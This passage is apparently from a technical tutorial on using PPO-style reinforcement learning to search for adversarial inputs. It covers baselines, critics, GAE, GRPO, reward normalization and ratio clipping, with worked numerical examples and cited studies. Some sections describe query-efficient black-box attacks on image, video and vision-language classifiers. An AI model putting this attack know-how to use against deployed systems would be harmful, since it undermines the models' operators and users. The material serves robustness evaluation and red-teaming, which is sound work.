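The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. We can take $b(s)$ outside the sum only if it is the same for every action. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) proves the result for any baseline computed from the states and actions that precede the action. Rewards from earlier steps meet the same condition, so a step's estimate can omit them.

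A baseline that depends on the draw whose reward it is subtracted from can bias the gradient estimate. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to the draw's own reward makes every estimate zero. Weaker dependence can also hurt training. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics, using a small probe to predict the baseline from the model's internal activations. The trained model averaged 40.7% on seven benchmarks when the probe used activations from the answer being rewarded, and 50.1% when it used activations from a second, independent answer to the same question.

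### A worked example

Suppose a reusable policy receives two starting inputs equally often, and each input has two possible changes. The rewards for the first and second changes are 5 and 4 on the first input, and 1 and 0 on the second. The policy has one parameter, a logit $\theta$ shared by both inputs, and picks the first change with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$, this probability is 1/2, and the score function is +1/2 for the first change and −1/2 for the second. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely and gives the following gradient estimate.

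| Baseline | Estimates for rewards 5, 4, 1 and 0 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5, −2, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 2.5625 |
| Overall mean, 2.5 | 1.25, −0.75, −0.75, 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Mean for each input, 4.5 and 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Averaging $n$ queries divides the variance by $n$. To reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient, the evaluator needs 41 queries with no baseline and 16 with the overall mean as the baseline. With each input's own mean as its baseline, one query gives the exact gradient.

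The variance is exactly zero in this example only because the two changes are equally likely and the gap between their rewards is the same on both inputs. If the second input's rewards were 3 and 0, the estimates would be 0.25 on one input and 0.75 on the other, with a variance of 0.0625. If the policy instead picked the first change 80% of the time, the original rewards would give estimates of 0.04 and 0.64, with a variance of 0.0576.

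In that last case, baselines of 4.2 and 0.2 would bring the variance back to zero, so the expected rewards of 4.8 and 0.8 aren't the best baselines. Schulman and colleagues claim only that subtracting the expected reward gives almost the lowest possible variance.

### Training the critic

An evaluator doesn't know the expected reward for each input in advance. PPO therefore trains a critic, a model $V_\phi(s)$ with its own parameters $\phi$, to predict it. The simplest method is ordinary regression on the rewards that the search has already collected:

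$$\min_\phi\;\sum_n\big(V_\phi(s_n)-\hat R_n\big)^2$$

$\hat R_n$ is the discounted sum of rewards that followed state $s_n$. A single $\hat R_n$ is noisy, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean return from that state, which is what the baseline should be. The critic learns from the same rewards as the policy, so training it requires no extra queries.

Schulman and colleagues update the policy using the old critic, then fit the critic to the new data. If they fitted the critic first and it predicted the latest rewards perfectly, subtracting its predictions from the rewards would leave zero, and the policy would have no gradient. They also limit how far the critic's predictions can move in one update, so that the critic doesn't overfit the latest batch.

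Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, measure a critic's quality by its explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a constant prediction. In the worked example, the four rewards have a variance of 4.25, and subtracting the mean reward for each input reduces it to 0.25, so the explained variance is 0.94. If the critic trains badly, its explained variance can be negative, and a constant would then be a better baseline.

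Since the baseline may use anything that doesn't depend on the action, the critic can receive information that the policy doesn't. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a language model to fill in Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time and gave the critic the solved grid. This critic explained more of the variance than one without the solution, and the model trained with it earned more reward. In a search for adversarial inputs, the critic could receive the results of other searches from the same starting input. The policy can still run without that information after training, because the evaluator no longer needs the critic.

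### Credit over several steps

The rewards that follow a step in a multi-step search depend on that step and on all the random choices after it. A critic can reduce this noise by predicting the later rewards. The basic quantity is the difference between what the critic predicted before a step and what it predicts after it, counting the reward in between:

$$u_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues analysed and named, adds up these differences with decreasing weights:

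$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,u_{t+l}$$

The discount is $\gamma$, and $\lambda$ is another number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ only $u_t$ remains, so the estimate uses one real reward and the critic's predictions for the rest. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted sum of the real rewards minus $V(s_t)$.

Suppose a three-step search earns rewards of 0.405, 0.288 and 0.405, with no discount, and the critic predicts remaining rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 before each step. The three differences, each the reward plus the next prediction minus the current one, are 0.105, 0.188 and −0.095. The advantage of the first step is 0.105 at $\lambda=0$, 0.175 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.198 at $\lambda=1$. The last figure is the total reward, 1.098, minus the predicted 0.9.

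A low $\lambda$ reduces variance but can introduce bias. Suppose the critic predicts a further reward of 1.0 from some image when the search will gain only 0.2. At $\lambda=0$, every step that leads to this image is credited with 0.8 too much reward, and more queries don't correct this error until the critic improves. At $\lambda=1$, the mistaken prediction cancels, but the estimate contains the noise of every later step. A discount below 1 also biases the estimated gradient of the total reward, even with a perfect critic.

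In Schulman and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, while $\lambda=0$ was too biased to learn well. They note that the estimate largely ignores differences more than about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps ahead. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) uses $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$ for standard PPO, which makes this about 17 steps. With these settings in a search of 300 queries, almost all the information about the ending in an early step's estimate would come through the critic.

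Longer episodes may therefore need a $\lambda$ closer to 1. In a test on reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.999888 so that about 40% of the final reward would reach the first token of an 8,192-token answer. This gave clearly better results than $\lambda=1$, although they ran only two random seeds. For the same 40% to reach the first step of a 300-step search, $\lambda$ would be about 0.997, before any discount. With $\lambda=0.95$, only two ten-millionths of the final reward would reach that step directly.

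A critic that has proved accurate can also make it unnecessary to finish an episode. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write olympiad proofs. If the critic had recently predicted the marks for a problem well, the model wrote only part of a proof and the critic's estimate replaced the final mark, as at $\lambda=0$. Otherwise the model finished the proof. The method exceeded the best score of a common critic-free alternative while using 2.5 times less computation to write proofs, but without the accuracy check it stopped improving early. A search that receives its reward only at the end of a long episode might need fewer queries if it used the same method.

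### When a running mean is enough

A critic is useful because different states have different expected rewards. A single-step search on one fixed input has only one state, so the critic would estimate a single number, and a running mean of past rewards does this just as well. An evaluator who starts a new search for each image, as Krone and colleagues do, can therefore omit the critic from a PPO version of the search.

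Viquerat, Duvigneau and colleagues (2021) do this for general optimization problems in *Policy-based optimization*. Their policy networks always receive the same input. They subtract the batch mean from each reward, divide by the batch's standard deviation, and then replace negative results with zero so that only above-average draws affect the policy. The baseline argument fails for this last step, which treats draws differently according to their own rewards. They accept some bias in exchange for less noise and more stable training.

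Subtracting only the batch mean is almost harmless, even though the mean includes each draw's own reward. With $n$ draws, it multiplies the expected gradient by $(n-1)/n$ and leaves its direction unchanged. A running mean from earlier batches avoids this scaling, but it lags when rewards are rising quickly.

### Using a group mean instead of a critic

A policy that trains on many starting inputs needs a different baseline for each, but that doesn't have to come from a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that is popular for training language models, draws several samples for the same input and compares them with each other. For a group of $K$ samples with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the advantage of sample $i$ is

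$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to search for failures. The policy writes several sets of questions about each photograph and earns a reward for valid questions that the model under test answers wrongly.

The group mean needs no training, but it requires repeated queries on the same input and is quite noisy in small groups. If half the samples succeed and each is compared with the mean of the others, Venkatraman and colleagues calculate a typical error of 0.19 for a group of 8 and 0.13 for a group of 16.

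Repeated queries also leave fewer inputs in each batch. With 800 queries, groups of eight cover 100 starting inputs, while a critic allows 800. Choi and colleagues show what this costs. If a batch has $B$ samples, $m$ of them per input, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac1B\,\Sigma_w+\frac mB\,\Sigma_b$$

$\Sigma_w$ describes how much the estimates vary between samples on the same input, and $\Sigma_b$ describes how much the average gradient varies between inputs. With the same baseline, using groups of eight samples per input multiplies the second term by eight. There is no such increase when attacking a single fixed input, because the whole batch is already one group.

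In Choi and colleagues' experiments, spreading samples over more questions made up for a much worse baseline. They trained two language models with the same compute. With two answers per question, each serving as the other's baseline, the models averaged 56.4% and 48.3% on 17 benchmarks. With eight answers per question and a refined version of GRPO, they averaged 56.8% and 48.0%.

Language-model developers often avoid critics because a critic is usually as large as the model being trained, and Choi and colleagues estimate that adding one roughly doubles the resources needed for training. This matters less in a black-box search, where the policy and critic can both be small networks on the evaluator's own computer. The expensive part is querying the model under test, and using the group mean as the baseline takes more queries per input than using a critic.

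The group mean also fails when every sample in a group gets the same reward. *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, points out that all the advantages are then zero, so the policy learns nothing from those queries. If a label-only search succeeds on 1% of samples, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success. A critic wouldn't help much here, because a correctly predicted failure also has an advantage close to zero.

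### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation only changes the length of the step when there is one fixed input, but with many inputs it also changes how much each one counts. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rate on an input is $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it doubles the input's gradient when $p$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by about ten when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), training with large groups then maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate.

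The effect is weaker in small groups. A group of eight with one success has a standard deviation of 0.33, so the division multiplies its advantages by about three, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also calculates. With continuous rewards, a small group does not limit the effect. If two changes to one image have rewards that differ by 0.001, the division gives them the same advantages as two changes to another image whose rewards differ by 1.

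An evaluator who wants the highest success rate over all starting inputs has a good reason to subtract the group mean and skip the division. The division gives more weight to inputs on which the search rarely succeeds, but it gives the same extra weight to inputs on which the search almost always succeeds, where there is little left to gain.

The division also doesn't correct a problem that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes. The paper considers only groups with both successes and failures, since the others produce no gradient. In these groups, a success on a hard input gets too little credit. If the true success rate is 1%, a lone success in a group of eight exceeds the group mean by 0.875 but the true success rate by 0.99. Over all groups, including those with zero advantage, subtracting the mean still gives the right gradient direction on average. The bias therefore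 matters most when an evaluator discards uniform groups and replaces them with mixed ones.

The best way to scale the rewards is still unclear. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed and tested 63 variants of GRPO on mathematics problems. One variant that scaled rewards differently raised the overall score from 47.8 to 50.9, but the size of this gain is uncertain because the search selected variants by that same score.

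### When critics help

The clearest evidence for critics comes from long tasks. De Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO with five versions without a critic, which used either a baseline such as the batch mean or no baseline, on five simulated control tasks. With ten random seeds for each setting, standard PPO did much better on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, the shortest and simplest. On that task, PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse, which they attribute to too many updates.

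The comparison favoured the critic in two ways. Standard PPO also used a discount and shorter stretches of experience, which the other versions did not. The groups contained episodes from different starting states, so the group mean was a poor baseline for any one episode. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) proves that a critic-free method for general tasks converges to the correct gradient as the groups grow, but large groups require many queries, which is a problem for an evaluator with a query budget.

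Results with language models are more mixed. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with a standard critic learned faster at first than one trained with GRPO, but their final scores on mathematics benchmarks were close, at 50.4% and 50.2% respectively. Making the standard critic larger did not reliably improve its predictions, which varied a lot between random seeds. A critic that reasoned in writing before giving its estimate raised the final score to 51.9%, but required about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO.

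Venkatraman and colleagues found that an ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, did slightly worse at predicting what programs do, and did much worse on Sudoku. They suspect that a poor critic early in training held back everything that followed. Their remedy is to combine the two baselines:

$$b=(1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}}+\rho\,V(s)$$

Here $b_{\text{group}}$ is the mean reward of the other samples in the group. The weight $\rho$ starts at zero and rises if the critic predicts rewards better than the group mean does. The program fits $\rho$ only on earlier batches, which keeps the baseline independent of the current draws. This combination beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but it did worse than the group mean on Sudoku.

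None of these experiments measures how many queries a search needs to find an error. But in a multi-step image search, as in the control tasks, states differ within an episode, and the group mean gives every step of an episode the same advantage. A critic can also predict value more easily from the classifier's current scores than from a half-written proof. A critic therefore seems a sensible default for a multi-step search over many starting inputs, provided its explained variance is well above zero.

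### Why dimension matters

Even a perfect baseline leaves a kind of noise that grows with the number of values the policy controls. A linear reward shows how much. Let the policy draw $\delta=\mu+\sigma z$, where $z$ contains $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and let the true gradient be a vector $g$ of length 1. With a perfect baseline, the advantage of a draw is $\sigma\,(g\cdot z)$ and the score function is $z/\sigma$, so the estimate from $n$ draws is

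$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(g\cdot z_i)\,z_i$$

Evolution strategies use the same estimate. Its component along $g$ averages 1, and the square of that component averages $1+2/n$. Each of the other $d-1$ components averages zero but has a variance of $1/n$. Adding these up gives the average squared length:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2=1+\frac2n+\frac{d-1}n=\frac{n+d+1}n$$

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is the component along $g$ divided by the length, or about

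$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\sqrt{\frac n{n+d+1}}$$

For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers and 50 draws, the cosine is $\sqrt{50/3123}$, or 0.13. The estimate is about 83 degrees away from the true gradient. A step along it raises the reward by only 13% as much as an equally long step in the best direction, which is still about seven times better than a typical random direction. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 1,000 draws, and reaching 0.9 takes about 13,000.

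The baseline is still essential. If the average reward is ten times the typical variation between draws, then without a baseline and with 50 draws, the cosine falls from 0.13 to about 0.013, which is no better than a random direction.

The errors in successive gradient estimates also partly cancel. If the gradient hardly changes over 20 updates of 50 draws each, the total movement has a cosine of about 0.5 with the true gradient, the same as one estimate from 1,000 draws. Real reward functions are curved, so the gradient changes as the policy moves and the errors cancel less completely.

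The other remedy is to have the policy control fewer numbers. A policy that changes each of the 150,528 numbers in a large photograph separately gets a cosine of 0.018 from 50 draws. Krone and colleagues use 32 by 32 changes and enlarge them, which brings the cosine back to 0.13. The formula doesn't apply directly to a neural network that picks a few pixels at a time, because the network's gradient depends on how its parameters affect all of its choices.

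## Updating the policy with the clipped objective

Estimating a gradient takes queries, but updating the policy's parameters only takes time on the evaluator's own computer. An ordinary policy gradient method discards each batch of queries after one update, while PPO makes many small updates from each batch. For example, with 2,048 queries, minibatches of 64 and ten passes through the data, PPO takes 320 gradient steps before making more queries.

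### Correcting for a changed policy

After the first of those steps, the policy is no longer the one that drew the samples, and repeating the ordinary update on them can move the policy far from anything it has tried. *PPO-CMA* (Hämäläinen, Babadi and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a policy that draws two numbers from a bell curve. Samples with negative advantages push the curve away from themselves, and each update that reuses them pushes it further. Collecting new samples between steps prevents this but requires more queries to the model.

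PPO instead reweights the old draws. The weight is the probability ratio, which compares how likely the new and old policies are to take the action that the old policy took:

$$w_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

In the earlier example with errors of 1, 2 and 4, training moved the probabilities of the three changes from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The ratios are 0.5, 0.33 and 1.6. Multiplying each error by its ratio and averaging over the old policy's draws gives 0.1 + 0.2 + 3.2 = 3.5, which is the new policy's expected error, calculated without any queries from the new policy.

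The correction is right on average, but with large ratios it is unreliable in any one batch. Suppose another change has an error of 4 and a probability of 0.001 under the old policy and 0.1 under the new one. It should contribute 0.4 to the new policy's expected error. In 95% of batches of 50 draws, it never comes up and contributes nothing. In most of the other batches, it comes up once, with a ratio of 100, and contributes 8. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes such corrections as valid in theory but liable to cause sudden shifts in the policy.

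A multi-step search has a further problem. The ratio corrects for the new policy choosing different actions, but not for those actions leading to different images later in the episode. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, bound the resulting error for an episode of $T$ steps without a discount. The true improvement can fall short of the reweighted estimate by at most

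$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

where $\xi$ is the largest possible total reward and $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. That distance is half the average of $|w-1|$ over the old policy's draws. In a single-step search, $T$ is 1 and the bound is zero, so the only trouble is noise. In a 300-step search with $D$ at just 0.01, the bound is 18 times the largest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. It still gives a reason to keep the new policy close to the old one.

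### The objective and its four cases

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed limiting the change by clipping the ratio:

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t\,\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is the advantage, $\kappa$ is the clip range, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch. The clip function replaces a ratio below $1-\kappa$ or above $1+\kappa$ with the nearer limit. Training updates the policy to increase $L^{\text{clip}}$. With a clip range of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, and a ratio outside them falls into one of four cases.

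| Ratio | Advantage | Without clipping | With clipping | Smaller value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Zero |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Active |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Active |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Zero |

A ratio of 1.3 with an advantage of +2 means that the policy has already made a good action 30% more likely. Clipping the ratio at 1.2 keeps the objective at 2.4 however much higher the ratio goes, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero for a ratio of 0.7 with an advantage of −2, where the policy has already made a bad action 30% less likely, because clipping the ratio at 0.8 keeps the objective at −1.6.

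The objective is −2.6 or 1.4 when the policy has mistakenly made a bad action more likely or a good one less likely, perhaps as a side effect of an update for other samples. In these cases the unclipped value is the smaller one. It still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the policy back. Without the minimum, the objective would be flat here too, at −2.4 and 1.6, and the policy could not undo the mistake from that sample. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) left out the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that the method performed extremely badly.

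Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Reweighting without a limit averaged −0.39, because it did far worse than random on one task. Clip ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. Their main alternative subtracted a penalty for the divergence between the old and new policies, and its best version scored 0.74.

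### The full loss and the algorithm

If the policy and the critic are parts of the same network, PPO trains them together. The quantity to maximize is then

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta)\;-\;c_1\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[(V(s_t)-\hat R_t)^2\big]\;+\;c_2\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[H(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]$$

The middle term is the critic's squared error in predicting the return $\hat R_t$. $H$ is the policy's entropy, so the last term rewards the policy for spreading out its choices, which counters the tendency of Gaussian policies to narrow too soon. The weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ are hyperparameters, though $c_1$ hardly matters when the policy and critic are separate networks. Schulman and colleagues used no entropy bonus in their robot tests.

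Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, used an entropy bonus when they trained PPO to change single pixels in pictures of traffic signs. Their policy has 8,192 possible actions, so its entropy is at most $\ln 8192$, or about 9. With their $c_2$ of 0.01, the bonus is at most about 0.09, while the penalty for each changed pixel is 1.

A complete search for adversarial inputs runs as follows.

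1. Choose the starting inputs and the query budget, and initialize the policy and the critic.
2. Run the current policy from the starting inputs. For every action, store the state, the action, the logarithm of its probability and the critic's prediction.
3. Build each input, check that it is valid and send it to the model under test. Store the reward, and log the query so that the worst valid input is never lost.
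4. When the batch is full, compute an advantage for every action from the rewards and the critic's predictions, together with the return that the critic should have predicted.
5. Shuffle the batch and split it into minibatches.
6. For each minibatch, compute the stored actions' log-probabilities under the current parameters. Subtract the stored ones and exponentiate to get the ratios, then take one gradient step on the full loss.
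7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for a fixed number of passes, keeping the stored probabilities and the advantages unchanged. These passes send no queries.
8. Discard the batch and return to step 2 with the updated policy, until the query budget runs out or, in a search on a single input, until the model errs.

Step 6 needs the probability that the policy gave the action when it chose it, with any mask applied. If the program recomputes the old probabilities after an update, every ratio is 1 and the correction disappears without an error message.

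### An early case with video classifiers

*Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Wang, Sha and Yang, 2021) uses this algorithm to choose which frames of a video to leave unchanged. The paper tests classifiers that return only the top class and its probability. Each input is a 16-frame clip, and altering fewer frames means searching over fewer numbers.

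The search starts by replacing the most eye-catching regions of the video with the same regions from a video of another class. At each step, the policy picks one frame to restore. It receives a reward of 1 if the classifier is still wrong, 0 if the classifier is correct again, and −1 if the policy picks a frame it has already restored. The episode ends in the last two cases. Wang, Sha and Yang used a clip range of 0.2 and report that PPO was more stable and needed fewer samples than REINFORCE, but they give no figures.

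Once the policy has chosen the frames, a gradient-free method called Sign-OPT shrinks the change. In attacks on one classifier where any wrong answer counted as success, the full search averaged 4,173 queries per video on one dataset and 2,637 on another, compared with 13,306 and 4,274 for Sign-OPT on whole videos. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trained policy, because the full search also restricted the change to eye-catching regions.

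The averages also leave out training, which took about 17,600 queries. Wang, Sha and Yang write that the policy saves that many queries within ten searches. By their own averages for two classifiers and two datasets, it breaks even after between 2 and 11 videos. This is a small number of training queries for a reusable policy, probably because choosing among 16 frames is a small problem.

### What clipping does not prevent

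On the first gradient step after sampling, the new and old policies are the same, so every ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. An evaluator who takes only one step per batch is therefore using the ordinary policy gradient method, whatever the clip range. If the learning rate is high, that one step can move the policy far outside the range.

Clipping also doesn't bound the ratio. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes its aim as removing the strong incentive to push the new policy away from the old one. When a sample's ratio passes the limit, its gradient becomes zero, so it doesn't pull the ratio back. Gradients from the rest of the batch can push the ratio further out, and so can the optimizer's momentum from earlier updates. With a clip range of 0.2, Wang, He and colleagues recorded ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks. They also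 found that the overall update would drive an already clipped ratio further out in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

Clipping also doesn't bound the divergence between the old and new policies, which researchers usually measure as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $-\log w$ over the old policy's draws. Suppose a policy picks three changes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an update moves these to 0.4, 0.6 and 0. If the batch contains only the first change, every ratio in the batch is 1. But the KL divergence is infinite, because the new policy can't pick the third change.

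In practice the average divergence often stays small anyway. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit on a simulated humanoid, while the mean KL divergence stayed small. Clipping may not be the reason. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed clipping, used a small learning rate, and still measured a small mean divergence on eight robot tasks. The unclipped version's very poor score of −0.39 in the original comparison came from a test that held the learning rate fixed, so a lower rate might have improved it.

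Clipping doesn't correct a wrong advantage. If the critic overestimates the value of the state before a useful change, that change gets a negative advantage, and PPO makes it less likely. Clipping slows this down but doesn't stop it. If ten batches repeat the mistake and each lowers the change's probability by the full 20%, the probability falls to 11% of its original value.

Raising the clipped objective doesn't guarantee a better policy. Schulman and colleagues describe it as a lower bound only on the unclipped, reweighted objective, and *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) points out that it is not a lower bound on the true improvement. In November 2026, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) still called the benefits of clipping "not well understood theoretically", although it proves a bound on the number of samples a simplified version needs.

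### Policies over thousands of numbers

When a policy controls many numbers at once, even tiny changes to each produce extreme ratios, because the ratio for the whole action is the product of the ratios for its parts. Take a policy that draws each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image from its own bell curve. Let an update move the means and leave the spreads alone, and let $\nu$ be the total distance moved, with each mean's shift measured in standard deviations. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Controlled GRPO*, a study of image generators, give the exact distribution of the ratio:

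$$\log w\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(-\frac{\nu^2}{2},\;\nu^2\right)$$

If every mean moves by 1% of its standard deviation, then $\nu=0.01\sqrt{3072}=0.554$. The log-ratio has a mean of −0.154 and a standard deviation of 0.554. The limits 0.8 and 1.2 correspond to log-ratios of −0.223 and 0.182, so the share of draws that stays inside is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.182+0.154}{0.554}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.223+0.154}{0.554}\right)=0.728-0.450=0.278$$

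where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 72% of the ratios fall outside the range, after a change that would be invisible in any single pixel's distribution.

Of the ratios, 45% are below 0.8 and 27% are above 1.2. The average ratio is exactly 1, but the median is only 0.86, because a few large ratios balance many small ones. PPO's clipping removes the gradient from a below-average draw when its ratio is below 0.8, and from an above-average draw when its ratio is above 1.2. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) observed this shift toward low ratios in image generators and found that clipping failed to restrain updates for samples with positive advantages. It corrects the shift by rescaling the log-ratios to centre on zero.

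The 72% applies to draws that did not influence the direction of the update. The ratios change far more for the draws in the batch, which did influence it. In 3,072 dimensions, random draws are nearly at right angles, so a gradient step moves the mean towards each draw with a positive advantage and away from each draw with a negative one. Suppose a batch has 50 draws with advantages of +1 or −1, and one plain gradient step covers the same total distance of 0.554. The log-ratios of those draws then shift by about $0.554\sqrt{3072/50}=4.3$ in the direction of their advantages. The resulting ratios are about 66 for draws with positive advantages and 0.01 for those with negative advantages. The clipped objective then has zero gradient for every draw, so further passes through the batch achieve nothing. To keep these ratios inside the range, the step could move each mean by only about 0.04% of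 its standard deviation.

Han and Sung (2019) saw the effect in much smaller problems in *Dimension-Wise Importance Sampling Weight Clipping for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They measured the share of samples that PPO had clipped by its last pass through a batch. It was 15% to 20% for simulated robots with 3 or 6 controls, and more than 60% for a humanoid with 17.

An evaluator can respond with a smaller learning rate, fewer passes or larger batches, but all three make less use of each query. It is usually better to give the policy fewer numbers to control. A policy that sets 48 numbers, such as the colours of a 4 by 4 grid of patches, can move each mean by 8% of its standard deviation before 72% of fresh ratios leave the clipping range. It also gets a more accurate gradient from the same draws than a policy that controls more numbers.

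Widening the clip range is less promising. *Beyond Fixed Morphologies* (Gallien, 2025) calculates that the chance of a ratio staying in range falls roughly with the square root of the number of controls, and proposes multiplying the clip range by that square root. This is reasonable for a robot with a few joints, but for 3,072 numbers it increases a clip range of 0.2 to 11, which makes the lower limit negative, so no ratio can reach it. Han and Sung instead clip the ratio for each number separately and add a penalty on the square of the overall log-ratio. After a 1% shift, practically none of the separate ratios would leave the range, so only the penalty would limit the combined change.

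The right clip range also depends on whether the code sums or averages the log-probabilities over all numbers. According to Wang, Priye and colleagues, practical programs for training image generators store the average. In the 3,072-number example, averaging shrinks a typical log-ratio from 0.55 to about 0.0002, so a clip range of 0.2 would never take effect. An evaluator should check which of the two the program computes before choosing a clip range.

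### Choices from a list and words in a text

A policy that picks one action from a list has a single ratio rather than a product of thousands, but the number of batches needed to make an action likely then depends on its starting probability. With 16 frames to choose from, each starts at about 6.25%, and clipping begins when a frame's probability reaches 7.5%. If the ratio never exceeded 1.2, raising a frame to 50% would take 12 batches. In the traffic-sign search by Bakos and colleagues, each of the 8,192 actions starts at about 0.012%, so reaching 50% would take 46 batches, each of which would have to include that action.

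When a search uses a language model to write text, the model produces a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. PPO usually computes and clips a separate ratio for each token instead of multiplying the ratios over the whole text. This keeps the gradient from vanishing, but does little to limit how much the distribution over whole texts changes. For example, if all 100 tokens of a sentence become 1% more likely, the sentence becomes 2.7 times as likely, but PPO clips none of the tokens because each has a ratio of only 1.01.

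Clipping also treats rare and common tokens very differently. In an example from Qi and colleagues, an update raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, far outside the clipping range, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. Another update lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 19% of the total probability but gives a ratio of 0.81, just inside the range. A search for unusual failures may depend on the rare tokens that clipping restricts most.

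### Limiting the divergence itself

Qi and colleagues attribute both problems to PPO treating each ratio as a measurement of the distance between the policies, when it is only a single noisy sample of that distance. Their alternative estimates the divergence directly. It drops a sample's gradient only if the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would move the policies further apart. In their tests on mathematics problems, language models trained this way learned faster and more stably than those trained with GRPO's ratio clipping.

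For bell-curve policies with fixed spreads, the KL divergence is exactly $\nu^2/2$, or 0.154 in the example above, so it doesn't have to be estimated from the draws in the batch. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the divergence rule to image generators. On a benchmark of how well pictures match detailed descriptions, one generator scored 48.1 after training with the rule, 47.8 with the recentred ratios of *GRPO-Guard* and 39.9 with ordinary clipping. A second generator scored 57.7, 49.0 and 46.8 respectively.

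Ping and colleagues' most relevant result for a query budget is about reusing samples. When they used each batch for two gradient steps instead of one, training with ratio clipping levelled off or got worse, while training with the divergence rule kept improving. They also tried dropping every sample beyond the threshold, including those whose gradients would have brought the policy back, and training collapsed. The update has to keep these corrective gradients, as the minimum in PPO's objective does.

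A high share of clipped samples doesn't always mean a worse result. On one task, Wang, Priye and colleagues compared their method, which clipped 9% of samples and had a final score of 0.8429, with an untuned method that clipped 96% and scored 0.8430. The two methods compute their ratios differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the scores suggest that tuning the clipping brought no gain on that task.

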